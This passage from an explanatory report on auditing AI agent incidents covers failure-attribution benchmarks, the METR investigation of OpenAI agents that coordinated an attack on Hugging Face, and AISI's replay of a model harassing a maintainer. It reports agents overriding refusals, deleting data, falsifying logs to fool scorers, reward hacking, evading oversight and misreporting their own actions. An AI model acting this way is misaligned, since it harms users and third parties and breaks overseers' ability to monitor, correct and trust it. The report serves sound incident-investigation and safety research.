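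The protection adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call. The operator has three days to produce records that match the fingerprints or it loses the claim, which gives it a strong incentive not to delete anything. But matching fingerprints show only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. They will still match if the software recorded something false, or if the log is missing work that an agent delegated to another agent with no recording software.

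### What nine incidents would have needed

Hua and colleagues also reviewed nine reported incidents and asked which records would have let software prove that an agent broke a rule. They worked from public accounts, so their analysis concerns what somebody could have proved if the right rule and records had existed.

| Incident | Records that could prove a violation | What they would leave undecided |
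|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | The database call, and any approval before it | Little |
| An OpenClaw agent deleted Yue's emails | Her approvals, and each deletion as a separate call | Which emails it deleted, if it used a shell command |
| A GPT-5.6 Sol sub-agent ran a command that deleted a user's home directory | Approval of that exact command | Which files the command would delete, and whether the user accepted losing them |
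| Alibaba's ROME agent opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | The connection's destination | Both acts, if they happened inside shell commands |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package store | Whether each operation read or wrote, and its result | Whether the agents or the setup were at fault |
| An attacker used a message in Morse code to get about $150,000 from Grok's crypto wallet | Recipient and amount | How the attacker persuaded the agent |
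| The agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 | Recipient and amount | Whether it was a mistake |
| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public website | The upload's destination | Any upload made from inside a program |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | The published text | Whether the text was defamatory |

The two payments are the easiest to judge. An auditor can check them against a payment cap or a list of permitted recipients using only the amount and name in the payment request, without establishing what the agent was trying to do.

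Shell commands are the hardest actions to audit. In four of the nine incidents, the record might contain a command without its effects. The GPT-5.6 Sol sub-agent's command used a shortcut for the user's home directory that expanded incorrectly, so even someone who read and approved the command might not have known what it would delete. Comparing the files before and after would show the effects missing from the command log. Neither record would prove much alone, because a comparison can show that files have vanished but not that a particular command removed them.

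Approvals are the other common gap. Hua and colleagues tested their system on τ³-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. The customers gave their approval in ordinary chat, which the software could not interpret reliably, and the system proved a violation in only 49 of the 274 runs that contained one (18%). After the researchers added tools that recorded approvals and similar facts as data, the system proved a violation in 164 of those runs (60%). Operators can add such tools before an incident, and skilled auditing afterwards cannot fully make up for their absence.

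Even if an auditor had the full text of the article about the maintainer, its exact timing and the agent's complete reasoning, people would still have to decide whether the article was defamatory.

### How well software finds the responsible agent and step

In Cincinnati, attribution was easy because one agent typed every command. When a mistake passes through several agents before anyone notices it, somebody has to read the transcript to find where it began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, the earliest one that determined the outcome. This took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

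Language models did poorly at identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The agent is easier to identify because a system has only a few agents, while a transcript may have dozens of steps.

By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the step where the decisive error occurred in 52.7%. Its method first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces the source and spread of each error, and has a model choose the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. Using the map, the method compared the table with the later reading and placed the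 error at step 16.

Most of the improvement in finding the exact step came from DeFA, not from newer models. When the same model read the whole transcript and answered directly, it named the right agent in 62.5% of cases but the right step in only 17.9%. It came within three steps of the error in 68.5% of cases, compared with 71.7% for DeFA, so the simple approach is almost as useful if a person is going to read that part of the transcript anyway.

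Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 artificial failures. Its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The location of the error is therefore far more certain than if an expert had judged it, but inserted errors may also be easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. After separate training on each benchmark, it found the exact step in 90.9% of the artificial failures and in 27.1% of natural ones from another benchmark.

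| Test | Type of failure | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results of 2025 | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, same failures | Natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues, TraceElephant benchmark | Natural | Not measured | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, 300 runs from Who&When Pro | Artificial | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, text runs from Who&When Pro | Artificial | Not shown | 90.9% |

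In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) provide a closer comparison by testing one method on both natural and artificial failures of the same system, Magentic-One. The method found the exact step in 31.0% of the natural failures and 80.9% of the artificial ones. In 636 of 811 artificial Magentic-One runs, the inserted error was the only step that did not match the orchestrator's log of its instructions. Guo and colleagues deleted that log before testing, but a method that could read it might score well without diagnosing anything. The results on natural failures are a better guide to real incidents, and they suggest that software will name the wrong step about half the time or more.

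Failures are easier to trace when the records include what each agent received as well as what it produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant from 220 natural failures and kept both kinds of record. A model that could search the full records identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, because it contains only outputs. Part of the error rate on Who&When may therefore reflect missing evidence, which no method could overcome.

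The benchmarks also define responsibility differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact and an overseer assigned to check facts lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting that error would have led to success. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the overseer did, because the run could still have succeeded until the overseer missed the invented fact. An operator who wants to prevent a repeat should probably fix both agents, but may fix the wrong one if the audit report names only one.

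All of these benchmarks label failed tasks, so, as with AgentForesight, the results may not carry over to unauthorised actions.

### Testing a suspected cause

Finding the step where things went wrong does not explain why the agent took it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can establish the reason by reading a finished transcript, because a reader can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely came before it.

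In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Such responses also carried the attack in 84.6% of the test tasks that could be classified. Their large share of the successes therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark was designed, and is weak evidence that they are especially dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's remedy resembles the paired tests that Wang and colleagues ran on rebuilt incidents, but it starts from a saved state of the original run. The auditor restores the system to a moment before the failure, changes only the suspected cause in what the agent reads, and lets the run continue. The timing matters because if an auditor restored the Cincinnati machine to its state after minute 4 and removed the forwarded thread, the agent would find 107 new directories that nothing in its history explained, and it might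 behave strangely for that reason alone.

An auditor who compares restored copies of a system only with each other can miss errors in the restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

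That experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. A model that runs on another company's servers, like the Gemini model in Cincinnati, may give different answers to the same input, so exact replay may be impossible. The auditor would then have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent installs the tool. This is expensive and probably worthwhile only when the result would change what the operator does next. The Cincinnati lab needed an enforced rule against unapproved installations whether or not the thread caused the agent to install the tool.

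### Why an agent's own account is not proof

Asking the agent what happened takes much less effort, but the Cincinnati agent gave two quite different answers. About 18 hours after the incident, it wrote to the overseer that it had tried to install the new skills, but that "the process failed because a necessary dependency" was missing. It asked for a better way to manage such dependencies and did not mention that it had lacked permission. In a later debrief led by the researcher, it called the same events "a catastrophic error" and admitted to overriding a direct order.

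The logs contradict the first account. The skills were installed at minute 4 and the program at minute 7, and the missing software stopped only the second login attempt. The first account also left out the issue of permission, even though the researcher had told the agent during the incident, "I did not approve it," and the agent had acknowledged the error.

The agent is franker about permission in its second account, but parts of that account are no easier to verify. It claimed that just before the researcher sent the thread, it had concluded that the lab's systems were "brittle". In the log excerpts, it first mentions this conclusion afterwards, when the researcher asks for the day's insights, though it may have reached it earlier. Its explanation of why it ignored the refusal begins, "My flawed logic was likely", which suggests it was guessing. In the published excerpts, neither account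 mentions the overwritten registry, which was the most serious damage.

An auditor has to check an agent's account of its actions against other evidence, because a language model has no recording of the process that produced them. When asked about an earlier action, it writes a new text based on whatever is now in its context, including the question. Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is better evidence, because nobody had yet asked it to explain itself, although Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the action.

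Cuadros and Maiga recommend structured questioning over relying on what an agent volunteers. The debrief did produce a fuller admission, but the agent had also received a formal correction and a new policy on system modifications by then, so the style of questioning may not be the only cause.

Testimony is still useful for deciding where to look. Even the misleading first message mentioned skills, and anyone who then opened the skills folder would have found the 107 directories two days sooner. An auditor can learn more by questioning the agent before telling it what the audit has found, and by asking which commands it ran and which files it changed before asking why. The auditor should record the questions with the answers so that later readers can see which ideas came from the agent and which from the person asking.

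## How two large incidents were investigated

The Cincinnati incident left a handful of commands and some chat messages, which one person could read in an afternoon, while OpenAI's July incident left more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long. Between late July and mid-August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. After one of its own tests went wrong in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead reran the scenario under changed conditions to find out why the model had behaved as it did.

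### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the OpenAI investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the reports' lengths as 91 and 37 pages. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which it used for most of the reading.

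OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days and later invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | A draft without firm conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million | Evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete record, and the discovery of falsified entries |

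The later visits added detail and corrected earlier findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the agents' message board, referred to a phase of some joint project. It was the name of an agent, which turned out to be one of the main coordinators.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the evaluation itself contributed. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the message boards that agents had created during training in May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

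### How messages led back to agents

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembly, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a few thousand that the investigators could not classify.

Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. To find a message's real author, the investigators had an analysis agent (a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol set to read transcripts) search for the tool call that wrote the message. A match showed the author's reasoning at the time and its next actions. The investigators also looked for agents that had read the message, to follow an assignment from one agent to another. Most names turned out to belong to one agent throughout.

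The same matching can test whether a set of transcripts is complete. An investigator picks messages from the board at random and searches the set for the transcript in which each was written. If only a third of the messages have a matching transcript, the set probably covers about a third of the activity. The sample has to come from the board because a search that starts from the transcripts cannot reveal a missing one.

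On their second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They traced only three of the 15 to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents the search had missed, the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which evidently left out most of the agents involved.

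OpenAI then used a simpler rule, collecting every transcript from the two models' ExploitGym runs that week in which the board's location was mentioned. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They traced six more to an agent but not to the exact action, mostly because a transcript ended too early or the agent's temporary computer had reset and erased part of the record. They did not find an author for the remaining message.

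METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of their activity there. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 99 were traced to an agent, so the true share is probably above 95%, but the sample is too small to show that it is well above. The 93 exact matches are consistent with the transcripts containing anywhere from 86% to 97% of the activity. A separate estimate that 3% to 4% of activity was lost to resets is consistent with that range.

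This test measures how well the transcripts cover the board, not how much the agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the package store, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would not appear in the larger collection.

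The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended but not when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate those times to establish the order of events. They searched for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times and predicted them from the neighbouring ones. The typical error was 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours. Because known times tend to cluster, the test provides little evidence of accuracy in stretches where they are sparse.

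### What the alerts had not revealed

OpenAI's alarms were about network scanning, an outage and unusual use of credentials. Nobody could have known from those alarms alone how many agents were cooperating or what they were trying to do.

The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of them ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

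The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget. The new agent, the PHASEONE agent mentioned above, then began giving out assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had worked on something that came from it, directly or through other agents. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information.

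The agents did not coordinate especially well. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none answered. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and after that some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. The analysis identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, so the drop in activity does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

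The reports differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. According to METR, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but they doubted that those answers would pass because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. On METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

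Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When they had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and they regard the two motives as hard to separate. Still, OpenAI also reports in its shorter account that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right answer.

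The distinction affects what would prevent a similar incident. Keeping solutions off the internet would not stop an agent that already has one. Telling agents accurately how a task is scored might stop such an agent, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, and the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

The missing check may also explain a discrepancy in the figures. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, yet OpenAI's models had failed only 22% of the tasks. Either the creators' estimate is too high for the version OpenAI used, or some models had passed tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

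The transcripts also showed that none of the agents tried to tell a human, which no alert could have revealed. A search found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few agents did refuse to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but their objections stayed on the board or in their own reasoning. An operator therefore cannot assume that one agent in a large group will report the others. Giving every agent an obvious way to reach a person would take little effort, but it would help only with agents that had noticed they lacked one.

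### What the investigators could not trust

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that do not match what the agent did. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people.

This is reassuring about the main findings but not conclusive. The search for falsified entries missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and a better forgery would be harder to find. An earlier search for deception did not find the problem.

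OpenAI's report seems to contradict METR's on this point. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The reports could both be right if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. An operator that relies on transcripts for monitoring would need to know which explanation is correct.

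The other weakness was that there was too much text for the investigators to read themselves. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they would contain about a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them. The investigators therefore depended on analysis agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of their own. Twelve searches covered the full collection, but the investigators had no time to use much of the analysis from three of them.

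The analysis agents made mistakes that people took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested the first had made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

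GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign that it had. This risk is greater for their descriptions of individual agents than for their count of messages traced to authors, because a match between a message and an author can be checked against the text. A future team could reduce the risk by giving a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model and by planting known cases to see how many the analysis agents find.

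### OpenAI's review of its training runs

METR's agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen. OpenAI investigated that itself, using models to review the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs.

In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for files, settings and weaknesses. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed its clock. The agent received a reward, which would have made similar behaviour more likely.

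The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted cases would have missed this increase. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from tasks in which agents were supposed to collaborate. An agent would leave a note, often only as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and realise that other agents were present.

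These trends make it plausible that training taught the agents to behave as they did in July. They do not prove it, because other things can change during a training run, such as how long agents work on each task. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed". A comparison training run with the loopholes closed would be better evidence.

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the growing misconduct "was not that hidden" and that reasonable monitoring would have caught it. The agents did write openly about what they were doing, which supports this, but OpenAI found the trends with monitors that it had improved after the event. OpenAI also says it was monitoring many of its frontier training runs before the incident. That is hard to reconcile with Rein and Kaufman's finding that reinforcement learning runs went unmonitored when their exercise began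 in July, unless the two accounts refer to different monitors.

Any such review depends on agents having written down their reasoning honestly. OpenAI had separately discovered that scoring models could read this reasoning during some training of recent models. Google's accidental experiment showed that a penalty on reasoning can teach a model to disclose less. *A review of Investigating the consequences*, from Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence that the exposure had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. It also notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

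### Running the scenario again

In AISI's July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

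In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI tested whether the model had attacked the maintainer because it mistook them for part of the exercise. A closer reading of the transcript might not settle this, since written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

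If a misunderstanding had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. The replay is therefore good evidence against that explanation, and the separate question makes it unlikely that the model failed to see the harm. A misunderstanding could still explain the attacks if the model did not believe what AISI told it. Models that suspect they are being tested may treat any statement about real people as part of the test.

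A similar doubt affects AISI's comparison with newer Claude models. The newer models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models could be behaving well because they think somebody is watching. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need a version of the scenario that the newer models do not recognise as a test.

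Replays also need many runs, because the same model can act differently each time. Suppose a model attacks in half of all runs and a warning lowers that to 40%. An investigator would need nearly 400 runs with the warning and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small replay that finds no effect can rule out only large effects.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's transcripts whether agents cheated because their tasks were impossible or because they spent longer on them. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the more reasoning they did, and an agent with an impossible task keeps going for longer. Investigators could separate the two effects in a replay by giving some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, stopping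 both groups after the same amount of work, and placing the same copy of the board where they might find it.

OpenAI did run one experiment of this general kind, testing how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It compared the sparse setup it uses for evaluations with the instructions and software from its commercial products. In preliminary results, the product setup reduced such attacks more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setup. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the results do not show which of them mattered. It had also taken the research model out of use by 25 July, and the test may have used other models.

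METR's investigators could not run the research model either. Even with access, they probably could not have reproduced the whole incident, because 1,200 agents reacting to each other would not produce the same conversation twice. It is more practical to replay one agent's decision from a saved state, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose. An investigator could return to the point where an agent first read about the attack, change the messages it saw, and count how often it joined over repeated runs.

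### METR's proposal and the 44 incidents

METR had published a plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. AI companies would systematically track incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, and independent researchers would lead or review that work. Those researchers would need broad access, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

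By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. OpenAI's incident was therefore not a one-off, but it is unclear how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unreported, or how many agent runs to compare them with.

The investigation at OpenAI carried out only part of the plan. Six of the investigation's seven questions had close counterparts in the plan, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about the role of ExploitGym. METR lists three topics from the plan that the agreement excluded: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Studying the first requires records from outside the incident, the second requires access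 to the model, and the third requires the training data. OpenAI provided none of these except one transcript from June, which the investigators had requested.

### Who controlled the findings

Critics objected to the arrangement's size as well as its scope. Three people had a few days to study an incident that had involved over a thousand agents, and they had to rely on a model that had taken part in it. Some denied that the result was independent at all, because OpenAI chose the period, held the evidence, could remove material from the report and would decide whether to invite anyone the next time. OpenAI could also take credit for welcoming outside scrutiny. Some of these critics want the law to require investigations of serious incidents and to give a neutral body full access.

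The terms restricted what readers can check. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and conditions of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. It removed details about how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than a hundred, and they had to paraphrase some of the others for publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether those paraphrases are fair.

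METR answers part of this criticism in the report. It states on the front page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also praises OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. It argues that bringing in outsiders early sets a good precedent, and it worries that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from doing the same.

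METR admits that this worry influenced some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. The report's counts are therefore more reliable than its tone. The completeness test is the best evidence that the outsiders made a difference. They showed that OpenAI's selection covered a minority of the activity, and OpenAI responded by supplying nearly all of it, though the published terms didn't require it to.

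These terms were still looser than some earlier ones. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested an open model for dangerous capabilities. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the whole post to OpenAI for approval.

Companies have since agreed to give outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like that of its employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

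| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss review, 2025 | Methods and results, within a narrow scope | Had to approve the text |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews with staff | Could redact anything not public, except the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
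| OpenAI, November 2026 | Embedded assessors from four organisations, each with an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Investigators with standing access can also start sooner. The three investigators at OpenAI spent part of their time finding out how the company had assembled the data, and they received the full message board only late on the last day of their first visit. OpenAI had shut down the research model four days before they arrived. People already working inside the company could have asked to test it before the shutdown, if their agreed scope allowed it.

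## What audits add to routine monitoring, and what they cost

Few operators could afford an investigation like the one at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 of free model credits. Even a small audit takes time that could go into better monitoring. Economists have studied a similar choice in law enforcement, where a government can check people's behaviour in advance or respond after an offence or an accident. They have used models to explain why it often makes sense to do both, although some of the models' assumptions fail for AI agents.

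### Lessons from law enforcement

*Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) starts from the premise that investigation can depend on how serious an offence is, while monitoring can't. For example, a speed camera monitors careful and reckless drivers alike, but the police can assign more detectives to a fatal crash than to a scratched door.

Suppose, for example, that the government wants the expected fine for an offence to equal its harm, and no offender can pay more than 100. If monitoring catches 10% of offences, an offence with a harm of 2 needs a fine of 20, and one with a harm of 10 needs the maximum of 100. An offence with a harm of 30 would need a fine of 300, which nobody can pay. The government can instead investigate enough of these offences to catch 30% of them, and fine each offender it catches 100.

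Mookherjee and Png conclude that monitoring alone should deter small offences, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, they argue that the fine should be as high as possible and that the government should vary how often it investigates. Monitoring is necessary when people don't report some offences adequately or when investigation is too expensive.

For an operator of AI agents, this suggests saving full audits for serious incidents. But the model relies on deterrence, and an AI agent has no money to lose and, once in use, doesn't normally learn that another agent was caught. The nearest equivalent to a fine is a penalty during training, which can teach an agent to evade the monitor, as Baum argued. An audit therefore prevents later harm mainly when people act on what it finds.

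The assumption about severity is also doubtful. Software can check risky-looking actions more closely than others, as approval gates do, but investigators may not know how severe an incident is until they have investigated it. The Cincinnati agent reported only a failed installation, so an operator who audited only serious-sounding incidents would have skipped that one. What the agent had the power to change is a better guide to which incidents to audit.

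*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares safety rules that apply in advance with lawsuits that follow harm. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In multi-agent systems, advance rules roughly correspond to routine monitoring and enforced rules, and lawsuits to an audit with consequences.

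A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), works this out mathematically. A firm spends x on care, which lowers its chance of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm H, which differs between firms. Each firm knows its own H, but the regulator knows only how H varies across firms. The ideal level of care minimises

x + p(x)H.

Under liability, injured parties sue with probability q, and the firm can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

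x + p(x) · q · min(H, y).

A firm with assets of $40 million that could do $100 million of harm, and has a 50% chance of being sued, takes as much care as if the harm were only $20 million. Regulation avoids this weakness, but the regulator has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lenient for the riskier ones.

The table shows an invented case in which half the firms could cause harm of 9 and half could cause harm of 81. The chance of an accident is 1/(1 + x), injured parties sue 49% of the time, and every firm can pay in full.

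| | Care taken by safer firms | Care taken by riskier firms | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Regulation alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 12.4 |
| Liability alone | 1.1 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Both | 2.0 | 5.3 | 11.6 |

Combining regulation with liability works best because a modest regulatory standard makes safer firms careful enough, while the threat of a lawsuit leads riskier firms to take much more care than the standard requires. Shavell proves that this holds in general, with two exceptions. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing to regulation, and if every injured party sues and every firm can pay, regulation is unnecessary.

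An agent has no assets, so liability gives it no reason to take care and only rules can restrain it. Its operator does have assets and can be sued, but Shavell notes that injured parties may never sue if they can't trace the harm to its source. An audit that traces the harm makes a suit more likely, so the prospect of an audit can make operators more careful even if the audit repairs nothing.

The assumption that firms know their own risks is doubtful for AI. OpenAI's leaders restarted their evaluations without knowing about the message board. Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms don't. In those cases, regulation can correct for firms that underestimate the risk. The model also assumes that everyone meets the standard, which no monitor can guarantee.

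### A simple model of yearly losses

The next model is an illustration with invented numbers. In a year, n incidents begin, and routine monitoring stops a share m of them before they do harm. Each of the others does irreversible harm h, such as a leaked secret, and would do continuing harm c if nobody repaired the damage. An audit finds a share a of the damage in time to prevent that part of the continuing harm. The yearly loss is

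n(1 − m)[h + (1 − a)c].

Suppose there are 100 incidents and monitoring stops 80 of them, so 20 get through. If h is 5 and c is 10, the loss without audits is 15 per incident, or 300 in total. If audits find 90% of the damage counted in c, the loss falls to 6 per incident, or 120 in total.

| Share stopped by monitoring | Loss without audits | Loss with audits | Saved by audits |
|---|---|---|---|
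| 80% | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 90% | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 95% | 75 | 30 | 45 |

Better monitoring lowers the total immediate value of auditing because it leaves fewer incidents to audit. An operator who could cheaply raise m from 80% to 95% should do that first, since it would save 225 without any audits. But each audit still saves a × c, or 9, however good the monitor is, so an audit that costs less than 9 pays for itself immediately.

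Over several years, audits also improve monitoring. Suppose the operator uses one year's findings to stop a quarter of the incidents that would otherwise have got past monitoring. Monitoring then stops 85% of incidents, and the next year's loss with audits falls from 120 to 90. Monitoring also helps audits, because the logs it collects let auditors find more of the damage.

The formula assumes that somebody audits every incident that gets through. If people notice only half of them, the loss is 210 instead of 120, so audits save only half as much. Averages can also mislead, because one intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may do more harm than a hundred minor incidents, and the operator can't know in advance which year it will happen.

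### Finding damage that a monitor was not looking for

A monitor can check only for problems its designers anticipated. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how this limitation caused problems in a computational biology lab testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

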